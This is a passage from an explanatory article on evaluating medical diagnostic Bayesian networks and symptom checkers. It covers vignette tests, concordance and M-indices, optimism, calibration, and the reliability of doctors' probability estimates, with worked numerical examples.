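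Using other people's cases avoids part of this problem. Jones and Jones (2022) tested their company's prototype, MidasMed, in *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy With Sparse History*. They used vignettes that another team had published with diagnoses in 2015, and included only the symptoms and history that a patient could report. MidasMed ranked the right diagnosis first in 28 of 30 cases (93%, 95% confidence interval 78% to 99%). Ada, the best of the other tools they ran on the same cases, did so in 22.

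One strength of this test is that the developers had not used the vignettes to build MidasMed. But they left out 15 of the 45 vignettes in the full set because the prototype did not yet cover those conditions. If those 15 counted as failures, the score would be 62%. Jones and Jones estimate that MidasMed covers about half of the disorders that a competent family doctor should recognise. A system with fewer diseases to choose from has fewer ways to be wrong, though they argue that adding rarer diseases would hardly affect the results on these mostly common cases.

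One of the two authors, an emergency physician, also entered the cases into MidasMed and the five rival tools they tested. Some rivals required answers that the vignettes did not contain, so he answered as a typical patient with the correct disease would. This favoured the rivals, since MidasMed accepts "unknown". Nobody can supply answers this way for a real patient, whose disease is not yet known.

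Expert approval has been enough to put networks into use. *Experience in Developing an FHIR Medical Data Management Platform* (Semenov, Osenev et al., 2019) describes a Russian platform that handled about 2,000 requests a day and had Bayesian models for 128 diagnoses. A model went live once at least two experts had checked it and agreed. The procedure called for real clinical cases in this check, which avoids the problem of invented findings, but the decision still depends on the experts' opinion.

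### What an invented patient leaves out

Someone who believes that heart attacks cause crushing chest pain will give that symptom to the fictitious heart attack patients they write, and a network built on the same belief will recognise those cases. Heart attacks that begin with nausea or tiredness would be missing from both the cases and the network.

Invented cases also misrepresent how common diseases are. Embolism is the favoured diagnosis in two of the six cardiopulmonary cases, but only about 4% of such patients in the Italian hospitals had one. A network that raised the alarm for every embolism and also for 30% of the patients without one would do well on both embolism cases. Among 1,000 real patients, it would raise 40 correct alarms and 288 false ones, a problem that a handful of cases chosen to be interesting can't reveal.

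Real data have gaps, too. In the Italian records, fever has no entry for 49% of patients, and the clotting test has none for 61%. A network must treat "not recorded" differently from "absent". In the worked example with pneumonia and heart failure, a breathless patient whose temperature nobody took has a 27% chance of pneumonia, but one who definitely has no fever has an 11% chance. The same difficulty arises in the invented Case 1, which does not mention a cough. The authors comment that the absence of a cough would be atypical, unless it went unreported because coughs are so common in chronic lung disease. A test on tidy cases reveals little about how often clinicians will confuse "not recorded" with "absent" when they enter a patient's data, or about what happens when a recorded value is wrong.

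### Do vignette scores predict performance on patients?

Most of the evidence comes from symptom checkers, and much of it concerns triage, the judgement of how urgently someone needs care. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022) warns that fictitious cases may overestimate accuracy, because real users enter their symptoms less reliably than researchers who copy from a clear description. It also notes that a case may have more than one correct answer, because a doctor might need a scan or a blood test to decide between them.

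Kopka and colleagues tested whether the choice of cases affects measured accuracy. They collected 8,794 posts from an online forum where people describe their symptoms to doctors, and drew posts at random until they had 45 that matched the mix of complaints people enter into symptom checkers. Two physicians decided how urgent each case was. Twelve symptom checkers gave the right advice for 67.8% of these cases, compared with 48.9% for the conventional vignettes of 2015. Tests with conventional vignettes can therefore also underestimate a system's accuracy.

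Part of the gap may come from the method. The conventional scores came from an earlier study, so the apps may have changed in the meantime. Two students entered the new cases, and Kopka and colleagues counted a case as solved if either student got the right advice. The ranking of the apps also changed. The leader on the old vignettes fell to seventh, and the app in eleventh place rose to third. Eight of the twelve apps scored within six points of each other on the new cases, so chance probably explains some of the reordering. The new cases are also only slightly closer to real patients. The complaints were real, but the physicians judged them from the text alone, and nobody checked what happened to the people who wrote them.

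The score also depends on who enters the cases. In the same study, the apps' mistakes seemed to lean more towards excessive caution on the new cases than on the old ones when one student entered them, but less so when the other did. Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, point out that vignette studies use few testers, so their accuracy figures reflect the habits of one or two people as well as the quality of the software. El-Osta and colleagues (2022), in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes*, had two laypeople and four experts enter 139 vignettes into one symptom checker, and three family doctors set the standard. The results varied so much that the researchers called for a new method of testing. In Imperial College London's *Study calls for improved methods of testing AI symptom checkers*,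 they say that the current use of vignettes "isn't serving the industry or the consumer".

Newer guidance keeps vignettes but gives them a smaller role. Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues (2022), in *Online Symptom Checkers*, propose 15 requirements for vignette tests. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, recommend at least 45 cases that reflect the intended patients, at least two people to enter them, and two panels of physicians to set the correct answers. They chose 45 mainly because one evaluator can manage that many. A system that gets all 45 cases right could still have an error rate of about 6%. Kopka and Feufel treat vignette testing as a preclinical step for choosing which systems should go on to a study with users and then a clinical trial.

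Software that plays the patient could supply far more cases and can answer questions that a written vignette leaves open, but so far it is a poor substitute for people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), researchers gave medical scenarios to human volunteers, who consulted an AI chatbot about what was wrong and what to do. The researchers then ran 300 simulated conversations with a language model in the volunteer's place. The simulated patients did better than the volunteers on average, and their results varied less. Their scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher on one scenario than on another, human volunteers scored only 2 to 3 points higher, depending on the chatbot, and for two of the three chatbots the margin of error included no relationship.

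Simulated patients vary widely in quality. *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* (2026), a review of 32 studies, found that simulated patients covered 34% to 94% of the relevant information and made things up in 0.3% to 5% of cases. *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* (2025) describes a simulated patient built on real hospital records that answered about 94% of questions correctly. If its errors are independent, a doctor who asks 20 questions has about a 30% chance of getting 20 correct answers. Where the hospital recorded nothing, the simulation has to leave a gap or invent an answer.

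## What does a concordance index measure, and what does it miss?

The experts also checked the cardiopulmonary network's concordance index for nine diseases. For each disease, the index is the share of patient pairs, one with the disease and one without, in which the network gives the patient with the disease the higher predicted risk. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every patient with the disease ranks above every patient without it.

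### Counting the pairs

With n₁ patients who have the disease and n₀ who do not, the formula is:

C = (pairs in which the patient with the disease has the higher probability) / (n₁ × n₀)

Suppose three patients have pneumonia and four don't. A network estimates the probability of pneumonia as 0.80, 0.40 and 0.15 for the first group, and 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 for the second. Pairing each patient who has pneumonia with each who doesn't gives 12 pairs. The first patient with pneumonia ranks above all four patients without it, the second above three and the third above two, so the concordance index is 9/12, or 0.75. A tied pair usually counts as half.

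For a disease that a patient either has or does not have, the index equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, often called the AUC. To draw this curve, we start with a cut-off so high that nobody counts as positive, then lower it past one patient at a time. In the example, the curve moves up by a third for each patient with pneumonia and right by a quarter for each patient without it. These steps divide the plot into 12 equal rectangles, one for each pair, and the nine under the curve represent the pairs in the right order.

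Counting pairs directly is tedious in a large study. For pulmonary embolism, the Italian records yield 68 × 654, or 44,472, pairs. *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Hand and Till, 2001) describes a shortcut, which is to rank all the patients from lowest to highest probability, add up the ranks of those with the disease, and subtract the smallest sum those ranks could have. In the example, the patients with pneumonia have ranks 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 15. Subtracting 1 + 2 + 3 gives nine, the same number of pairs as before.

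Magrini and colleagues define the index differently, as the proportion of affected patients with "a predicted risk greater than any patient not affected by the disease". Taken literally, this counts only affected patients who rank above every unaffected one. In the example, only the patient at 0.80 does, so the score would be 1/3 instead of 0.75. The wording is probably loose, because with 16 pneumonia patients the literal definition could only give a multiple of 1/16, such as 0.8125 or 0.875, and the paper reports 0.826.

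*The C-index illusion* (2026), a paper on models that predict survival, cites evidence that the choice between versions of the concordance index can change which model scores better.

### Same ranking, different probabilities

The index depends only on the order of the probabilities. The two invented networks below rank five patients identically, and both score 1.0.

| Patient | Network A | Network B |
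|---|---|---|
| Sick | 0.90 | 0.019 |
| Sick | 0.60 | 0.018 |
| Healthy | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Healthy | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Healthy | 0.005 | 0.005 |

A doctor who acts on these numbers needs a decision threshold, the probability of disease above which testing or treating is worthwhile. For a dangerous disease with a safe test, the threshold might be 2%. At that threshold, a doctor using Network A would test both sick patients, and one using Network B would test neither.

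A real model can also have a high concordance index but inaccurate probabilities. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examine ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, the model's probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 of the women had cancer. They then adjusted the probabilities to fit the observed frequencies without changing their order. The index stayed at 0.911, but at a decision threshold of 10%, the adjustment reduced missed cancers from about 20 to 7 and increased false alarms from about 164 to 269.

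A diagnosis network can make the same kind of error if it starts from the wrong prior probability. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is:

odds after the findings = odds before the findings × strength of the evidence

If the prior odds are too high, the network multiplies every patient's odds by the same wrong factor, so the patients' order stays the same and so does the concordance index. If the cardiopulmonary network's prior for embolism is 9% instead of 4%, its odds are 2.4 times too high, and a patient whose probability should be 20% gets 37%.

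A high index means that the network uses the findings to rank most tested patients with the disease above most of those without it. A good ranking matters because a poor one is harder to repair than probabilities that are too high or too low. Van Calster and colleagues could correct the ADNEX probabilities with a simple formula, but a formula that keeps patients in the same order cannot improve their ranking. If a network scores 0.5 because it ranks patients at random, no decision threshold will make it useful.

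Van Calster and colleagues point out that no score marks the point where a model becomes useful, because the index doesn't account for the harm of a missed disease or a false alarm. Researchers still label the scores. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, quote one paper that calls scores from 0.6 to 0.7 "poor" and another that calls them "acceptable". They found no scientific basis for the usual boundaries at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

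These boundaries seem to influence what researchers publish. White and colleagues extracted 306,888 values from the abstracts of medical papers and found more than expected just above each boundary and fewer than expected just below. They suspect that some researchers reanalyse their data until the score looks good, though not always deliberately. They list testing a model on the data used to develop it as one way to inflate a score.

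### The cardiopulmonary network's scores

Magrini and colleagues scored the network twice for each disease, first using only the clinical presentation and then using all available findings. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Disease | Patients with it, out of those judged | Clinical presentation only | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute atrial fibrillation | 31 of 308 | 0.81 (0.69 to 0.91) | 1.00 (1.00 to 1.00) |
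| Heart failure | 76 of 675 | 0.88 (0.83 to 0.92) | 0.96 (0.94 to 0.98) |
| Flare-up of chronic bronchitis | 85 of 616 | 0.93 (0.89 to 0.96) | 0.91 (0.86 to 0.95) |
| Angina without infarction | 22 of 264 | 0.79 (0.66 to 0.89) | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.96) |
| Infarction | 93 of 722 | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.80) | 0.98 (0.97 to 0.99) |
| Pneumonia | 16 of 440 | 0.83 (0.68 to 0.94) | 0.94 (0.90 to 0.98) |
| Pulmonary oedema | 80 of 697 | 0.89 (0.85 to 0.92) | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.99) |
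| Pulmonary embolism | 68 of 722 | 0.82 (0.77 to 0.88) | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99) |
| Collapsed lung | 23 of 677 | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.93) | 1.00 (1.00 to 1.00) |

The scores from the clinical presentation matter most to a doctor deciding which tests to order. They range from 0.75 for infarction to 0.93 for a bronchitis flare-up. With all the findings, they range from 0.90 to 1.00. Magrini and colleagues write that these later scores are all above 0.94, but two are close to 0.90.

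The score for a bronchitis flare-up falls from 0.93 to 0.91 when the network gets more information. Extra findings should improve the ranking on average, so the network may be handling one of the test results incorrectly, although the fall is small enough to be chance.

The two perfect scores may come from findings that practically define the disease, and their intervals are misleadingly narrow. Magrini and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing patients at random from the original sample, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score each time. If the ranking is perfect in the original sample, it is perfect in every resample too, so the interval would be 1.00 to 1.00 even with only two patients.

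For pneumonia, the index comes from 6,784 pairs, but these include only 16 patients with the disease. This is why the first interval runs from 0.68 to 0.94, a range in which the true score could be mediocre or excellent. The score also excludes 282 of the 722 patients because the doctors gave no verdict on pneumonia for them. If these patients were harder to diagnose, the score is too high.

The table covers nine of the 38 acute diseases the network is meant to diagnose, so doctors have no measure of how well it ranks patients for the other 29. The team's rule was to score a disease if more than a quarter of the patients had a recorded verdict and more than 5% had the disease. Pneumonia (4%) and collapsed lung (3%) were too rare to qualify. Upper airway infection appears to qualify, since doctors found it in 62 of the 449 patients they judged, but the paper gives no score for it.

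### Why the scores are probably too high

The team used the same patients to build, repair and score the network, so the score measures its apparent performance. "Optimism" is the statistical term for the amount by which apparent performance exceeds performance on new, similar patients.

Some optimism comes from setting the parameters. If several of the 16 pneumonia patients happened to cough up blood, the update would link that symptom more strongly to pneumonia, and the network would then detect pneumonia more easily in those same patients. The doctors' estimates limit this effect by holding many parameters close to their original values. This part of the optimism may therefore be modest, but nobody appears to have measured it.

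Refining a network can inflate its measured index further. *Challenges in the Analysis of Mass-Throughput Data* describes how researchers can overfit by trying a series of models on the same small sample and keeping the one with the lowest measured error, which may not be the best model. Suppose five versions of a network all have a true index of 0.80 for pneumonia, and their measured scores vary independently by as much as the published interval implies. The highest of the five scores would average about 0.88. For embolism, which has more patients, it would average about 0.83. Scores from the same patients tend to rise and fall together, so the real effect would be smaller.

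*Machine learning for medical imaging* calls it "overfitting by observer" when a researcher keeps adjusting a method after seeing its scores. The paper cites a demonstration in which such adjustments produced better-than-chance results on randomly generated data. This happened even under cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly fit a model to most of the data and test it on the rest.

The published confidence intervals do not correct for optimism. The team seems to have kept the final network fixed and resampled only the patients used to score it. This shows how much the score might vary by chance from sample to sample, but every resample still consists of patients whose data were used to develop the network. Both ends of each interval are therefore probably too high.

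Bootstrapping can estimate optimism if the developers rebuild the model in every resample. *Prediction of pulmonary infection during chemotherapy in non-small cell lung cancer* describes the procedure for a much simpler model:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the original patients, with repeats.
2. Repeat the entire process of building the model on that sample, including the choice of variables.
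3. Score the new model on the resample, then on the original patients, and record the difference.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and subtract the average difference from the original score.

If the original score is 0.90, and the rebuilt models score 0.92 on average in their own resamples but 0.86 on the original patients, the optimism is 0.06 and the corrected score is 0.84.

Each rebuild must repeat every choice that the data influenced. For example, *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* describes a model with a setting that limits how strongly it responds to each finding. The researchers chose this setting again in every resample. If they had kept the original, they would have missed the optimism that came from choosing it.

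*Beyond AUC* warns that even the full procedure can leave scores too high in small samples. One reason is that a resample contains about 63% of the original patients on average, so many of the patients used to test a rebuilt model were also used to build it. *Beyond AUC* suggests versions of the bootstrap that may correct for this better.

Repeating the whole process would be much harder for the cardiopulmonary network. A computer could run the simulation hundreds of times, though slowly. But the doctors would also have to look at the scores, search the graph for faults and estimate the probabilities again for each resample. They would need to do this without using what they had learned from earlier resamples, which is impossible because they would remember any missing arrow they had already found.

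Developers could still make a partial correction by keeping the final graph and the doctors' estimates fixed and repeating only the simulation. This would measure the optimism from setting the parameters but not from the repairs, so the true optimism would probably be larger. It is simpler to set some patients aside before refinement begins and score the network on them once, at the end.

### One disease at a time

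Each score in the table compares patients with one disease to everyone judged not to have it. A doctor making a differential diagnosis has to decide which of several diseases one patient has. A network can separate the two groups perfectly for every disease and still choose the wrong disease for a patient, as in this invented example.

| Patient's true condition | Probability of pneumonia | Probability of heart failure | Probability of neither |
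|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Heart failure | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The patient with pneumonia has the highest probability in the pneumonia column, and the patient with heart failure has the highest in the heart failure column. Both diseases therefore have a concordance index of 1.0. But a doctor reads along the row to compare diseases for one patient, and the network ranks heart failure first for the patient with pneumonia.

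A comparison with everyone else also mixes easy pairs with hard ones. Suppose 80% of the patients without an embolism are easy to tell apart from those with one, and the network orders 95% of these pairs correctly. The other 20% have diseases that closely resemble an embolism, and the network orders their pairs correctly only half the time. The index would be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.86, although the network would be useless for the patients a doctor most needs advice about.

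The low score for angina without infarction may be due to which patients were in the comparison group. The paper's appendix lists 73 patients with an acute coronary event, but the table of scored diseases includes only 22 with angina alone. The other 51 probably had an infarction and were put in the comparison group. If the team ranked patients by the probability of any coronary event, as the odd result for the third fictitious case suggests, those 51 would have high probabilities but be counted as free of the disease. This labelling error would make the score too low.

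Hand and Till designed the M-index for comparing several diseases. For diseases *i* and *j*, we take one patient with each and check whether the patient with *i* has the higher probability of *i*. The share of pairs in which this happens is A(i|j). We then do the same with the probability of *j*, which gives A(j|i), and average the two shares to get A(i, j). With *c* diseases, M is the average over all the pairs of diseases:

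M = 2 / (c(c − 1)) × the sum of A(i, j) over all pairs of diseases

The M-index measures how well the network separates each disease from each of the others, and it gives every pair equal weight, however common the diseases are. Thousands of easy comparisons with other patients therefore can't hide poor separation of embolism from pneumonia, although averaging across pairs still can. Twenty diagnoses make 190 pairs, so the 0.91 reported for the 2021 successor could mean that it does no better than chance on 19 pairs and scores about 0.96 on the rest. A table of scores for each pair would show any that the network separates poorly.

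M shares some of the ordinary index's limitations. It depends only on the order of the probabilities, so dividing them all by 100 leaves it unchanged. It also compares patients with each other rather than diseases within one patient, so M is 1.0 in the three-patient example even though the network puts the wrong disease first for one patient.

Scores are also hard to compare between networks that cover different numbers of diseases. Hand and Till calculated M for diseases evenly spaced along a single scale. If neighbouring diseases are one standard deviation apart, M is 0.76 for two diseases, 0.81 for three and 0.88 for five. M rises because each extra disease adds pairs that are far apart and easy to separate, even though the network is no better at separating neighbours.

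The M-index also assumes that each patient has exactly one of the diseases. Many heart and lung patients have more than one, as the man in the first fictitious case probably does. Developers could treat every combination as a separate category, but nine diseases make 512 combinations, and most would have few or no patients.

*Multi-dimensional Bayesian network classifiers* (Gil-Begue, Bielza and Larrañaga, 2020) reviews measures for networks that assign several categories to the same case at once. One strict measure counts a patient as correct only if the network is right about every disease. If a network is right about each of nine diseases 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all nine right for only 63% of patients. That figure is closer to what a doctor would experience than nine separate scores, but it counts a missed embolism the same as a missed bronchitis flare-up.

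### Different patients, different score

The index also depends on the case mix, meaning how varied the patients are, so the same network can score differently on different groups. In the first example, the network scored 0.75 on three patients with pneumonia and four without. Adding three obviously healthy people with a probability of 0.01 each creates nine more pairs, all in the right order, and raises the score to 18/21, or 0.86. Removing the patient at 0.05 from the original seven lowers the score from 0.75 to 6/9, or 0.67.

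Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, measured this effect in simulated patients. They developed a model in one population and tested it in another where the finding used for prediction varied a quarter less but had the same effect on the outcome. The typical index fell from 0.92 to 0.88, although the model was still correct. In another simulation, the finding varied more but had a weaker effect than the model assumed. The index stayed at 0.92, which concealed the error, because a correct model would have scored about 0.96.

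Similar effects appear in real patients. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites a study of a coronary heart disease model in which the index rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. When ages vary more, more pairs consist of an older, high-risk person and a younger, low-risk person, and these pairs are easy to order.

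Researchers can separate the effect of case mix from that of errors in the model by calculating what the index would be if the model's probabilities were correct for the new patients. They use these probabilities to simulate which patients have the outcome, then score the model against the simulated results. Nieboer and colleagues did this for a model that predicts death after brain injury. It scored 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one of those studies, it scored 0.68 when a correct model would have scored 0.69, so the case mix explained most of the fall. In another, it scored 0.69 when a correct model would have scored 0.77, which points to errors in the model.

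The Italian records cover only patients admitted to hospital. An emergency department also sees people with a pulled muscle or a panic attack who go home the same day. If many of them were easy to rank below the patients with an embolism, including them would raise the index for embolism, even if the network were no better at telling an embolism from heart failure.

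## Are the probabilities accurate enough to act on?

A doctor who sees a 3% probability of pulmonary embolism may send the patient home without a scan. That is reasonable if about 3 in 100 such patients have an embolism, but dangerous if 12 do. The concordance index can be the same in both cases, so researchers also have to check calibration.

### Measuring calibration

The main tool for checking whether predicted probabilities are accurate is the calibration plot. Researchers sort patients into groups with similar predicted probabilities, often ten groups of equal size, and find the share of each group that has the disease. They plot the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. If the predictions are accurate, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the predicted probabilities are too high.

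*Simple and accurate prediction of the clinical probability of pulmonary embolism* reports such figures for a simple model tested on 400 patients, 165 of whom had an embolism.

| Predicted probability | Patients who had an embolism |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 2% |
| 11 to 50% | 28% |
| 51 to 80% | 67% |
| 81 to 100% | 94% |

Each observed share falls within its band, which is encouraging, but the bands are wide. The table would look the same even if the model had badly overestimated risk in the second group by giving most of those patients a probability of about 45%. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the impression a plot gives depends on how researchers group the patients. Researchers can instead fit a smooth curve to data from individual patients.

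Two numbers, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope, summarise the plot. They come from fitting a line to the logarithms of the odds:

log odds of having the disease = intercept + slope × log odds predicted by the network

A perfectly calibrated network has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. To check whether the probabilities are too high or too low on average, researchers usually fix the slope at 1 and estimate only the intercept. The ovarian tumour model ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, so its odds of cancer should have been about 2.2 times as high. Its slope was 0.93, close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference. ADNEX therefore underestimated the odds by a similar factor for low-risk and high-risk patients.

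A calibration slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. For example, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, the true odds are the square root of the predicted odds. Patients given a 90% probability (odds of 9) have true odds of 3, or 75%. Patients given 10% have a 25% risk, and those given 50% have a 50% risk. The average prediction can therefore match the observed rate even when the predictions are too extreme at both ends. A slope above 1 means the probabilities are not extreme enough.

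A well-calibrated network can still be of no use to a doctor. If 4% of patients have an embolism, a network that gives everyone a probability of 4% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor distinguish patients who have one from those who don't. Errors can also cancel within a group. A 20% prediction looks accurate if half the patients who receive it have a true risk of 10% and the other half 30%. Van Calster and colleagues consider it practically impossible to get the probability right for every combination of findings, but researchers can check important subgroups, such as older and younger patients, by drawing a separate calibration plot for each.

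### BayPAD's accuracy and its overconfidence

BayPAD, the embolism network that the cardiopulmonary team later extended, diagnosed patients well but still gave misleading probabilities. *Bayes pulmonary embolism assisted diagnosis* (2007) describes a test on 750 patients from a prospective study in an Italian hospital. Doctors there had confirmed embolisms by angiography, an X-ray of the lung arteries after an injection of dye, or ruled them out with a lung scan. The network diagnosed 88.6% of patients correctly before refinement, and afterwards 97.2% of the training sample and 98% of the validation sample.

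According to a critical appraisal from Washington University (2018), the developers refined the network on 500 randomly chosen patients, which leaves 250 for validation. They kept a change only if it improved accuracy and agreed with the medical literature. Among the 500, refinement cut missed embolisms from 17 to 6 and false alarms from 40 to 8.

The 98% is better evidence than the apparent performance of the later cardiopulmonary network, because the developers seem not to have used those patients to build BayPAD. But the test may have been too easy. BayPAD can recommend further tests before it gives a diagnosis, and it recommended angiography for about a third of patients. If it then received the angiography result, it was using the same test that established the correct diagnosis.

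The refined network had an intercept of −0.05 and a slope of 0.62. Putting these values into the formula gives the following risks.

| Probability from BayPAD | Risk according to the fitted line |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 99% | 94% |

BayPAD ruled out an embolism below 5% and diagnosed one above 95%. According to the calibration line, a patient with a predicted probability just below 5% had about a one in eight chance of an embolism. The 2007 paper calls the calibration satisfactory, "despite a tendency to exaggerate the effect of the findings". Washington University reports no significant over- or underestimation of risk. That is true on average, but it gives little reassurance to a doctor deciding whether to stop testing a particular patient.

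Such a network can still be 98% accurate if few patients have predicted probabilities near the cut-offs. Of the 296 training patients whom BayPAD classified as free of embolism, 6 (2%) had one. On the fitted line, a predicted probability of 0.2% corresponds to a risk of 2%. So many of the 296 may have been classified correctly but given a probability of embolism about ten times too low. This comparison is rough, because the slope may come from a different group of patients.

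Developers can correct this kind of error by recalibration, which means replacing each probability with the one from the fitted line. They need to fit the line on one group of patients and test it on another. *Cite What You Explore* (2026) did this for language models that predict eight diseases. It measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for disease, 0 for no disease). The original probabilities had a larger error than giving every patient the average risk of the disease. Recalibration reduced the error for all three models.

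### Counting the same evidence twice

A network becomes overconfident if it treats related findings as independent. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10% of patients have pneumonia, and that fever occurs in 70% of those with pneumonia and 10% of the others. Suppose also that half of feverish patients have chills, whether or not they have pneumonia, and that nobody has chills without a fever. Once the doctor knows about the fever, the chills add no information about pneumonia.

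Among 1,000 patients, 80 have both fever and chills, and 35 of those 80 have pneumonia. The correct probability of pneumonia for a patient with both symptoms is therefore 44%, the same as for fever alone.

A network without an arrow between fever and chills would treat the chills as new evidence. Chills occur in 35% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of the others, so they multiply the odds by seven, just as fever does:

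odds of pneumonia = 1/9 × 7 × 7 ≈ 5.4

This gives a probability of 84%. If sweating were related to fever in the same way, adding it would raise the probability to 97%, although the true probability would still be 44%.

The mistake also affects patients without symptoms. A patient with neither fever nor chills has a 3.6% chance of pneumonia, but the network reports 2.5% because it treats the absence of chills as further evidence against pneumonia. Its probabilities are too extreme in both directions, so the calibration slope falls below 1. In these 1,000 patients it would be about 0.61, almost the same as BayPAD's. This doesn't prove that BayPAD counted evidence twice, since overfitting and overconfident estimates also lower the slope.

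An arrow from fever to chills fixes the problem, because the network then uses the probability of chills given both fever and pneumonia. Intermediate variables can also fix it. In the cardiopulmonary network, for example, the pulmonary shunt causes both breathlessness and low blood oxygen, so the network does not treat them as two unrelated signs of pulmonary oedema. Both methods work only if the experts know about the relationship and remember to include it.

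### Can doctors supply the numbers?

In the 1960s, developers of diagnostic programs lacked enough patient data to calculate probabilities. In *Subjective probabilities in medical diagnosis* (1969), Gustafson, Edwards and colleagues proposed using physicians' estimates instead. Leaper and colleagues tested this idea in 1972 with a program from Leeds that used Bayes' rule to distinguish seven causes of acute abdominal pain. They ran the program on 472 patients twice, once with probabilities from a survey of real patients and once with estimates from six clinicians.

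Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* reports that the program performed significantly worse with the clinicians' estimates. The patients and the program were the same, so the estimates must have caused the difference. Leaper and colleagues in Leeds concluded that large surveys of patients were still necessary. But they compared only the final diagnoses, which doesn't show what was wrong with the estimates.

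In *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities*, first presented in 1989, Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (2013) checked 999 probability estimates made by three heart specialists at a London children's hospital. The specialists had estimated how often newborns with each of 27 heart diseases would show particular findings. The researchers compared these estimates with data they later collected on 200 babies.

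Many of the estimates were accurate. The specialists expected 30% to 40% of babies with an underdeveloped left heart to grunt when breathing, and 7 of 19 (37%) did. Of 297 findings that they gave a probability between 41% and 50%, 44% occurred. But they expected every baby with non-urgent heart disease to be referred for a heart murmur without symptoms, and only 11 of 21 were.

The probabilities were somewhat too extreme, and the zeros were the most serious problem. The specialists had given a probability of zero to 3,210 of the possible findings in these babies, but 74 of those findings (2.3%) occurred. Under Bayes' rule, even one finding with zero probability for a disease rules that disease out, whatever the other evidence. A network that used these zeros could therefore have ruled out the correct diagnosis in up to 74 of the 200 babies. Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest treating such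 estimates as a range from 0% to 4%.

They also suggest that their specialists did better than the clinicians in Leeds because researchers had studied the symptoms of newborn heart disease more carefully than those of abdominal pain. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the data, because the specialists had in mind what they would see in their own hospital, but the findings came from other doctors over the telephone.

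Doctors seem to do worse when they estimate the probability of a disease in a particular patient. In *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision making*, 84 doctors estimated the probability of each possible diagnosis in one patient with chest pain. The totals for each doctor ranged from 44% to 290% and averaged 137%. *Estimating disease likelihood* discusses a survey in which fewer than one in ten clinicians came within 20 percentage points of the correct probability of a clot in a leg vein. Most estimates across the survey's three scenarios were too high. Network builders mostly ask how common a finding is among patients with a disease, and the software combines the answers. This prevents the probabilities of mutually exclusive diagnoses from adding up to more than 100%, but it doesn't correct errors in the estimates that go in.

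### How much error can a network tolerate?

Many network builders believe that small errors in the probabilities hardly matter. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* supports this view with the noise experiment described earlier, in which even large random errors barely changed the average probability of the correct diagnosis.

Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated that experiment on Hepar II, a network covering 11 liver diseases, and found that the average could be misleading. The average even rose as they added noise, probably because random changes tend to raise the diseases' very low starting probabilities. For individual patients, the probabilities changed enough to alter the order of the most likely diagnoses.

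They then measured how often the top diagnosis was correct in Hepar II and seven other networks after altering the probabilities. They added random errors, made the probabilities more extreme to imitate overconfident experts, or made them less extreme to imitate underconfident ones. Small errors had little effect in any of the networks. At the upper end of this small range, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.6, which turns a probability of 10% into 15% or 7%. With larger errors, accuracy fell least for overconfidence and most for underconfidence.

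Overconfidence can affect a doctor's decisions even when it doesn't change the most likely diagnosis. Suppose pneumonia has a prior probability of 10%, and a patient has three independent findings that each triple the odds. The correct probability is 75%. If overconfident experts believe that each finding multiplies the odds by five, the network will calculate 93%. Pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis either way, so both answers would count as correct in the experiment. But a doctor might order another test at 75% and start treatment at 93%.

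Even small errors can matter when a doctor acts on a low probability. If the true risk of an embolism is 3% and the network divides the odds by 1.6, it reports 1.9%. A doctor who tests patients above 2% would send this patient home. The same error would hardly matter for a patient with a 60% risk, who needs a scan in any case.

### From probability to decision

The decision threshold depends on the harm of testing or treating someone unnecessarily compared with the benefit of doing so for someone with the disease. If *p* is the probability of disease, acting is worthwhile when

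*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × harm

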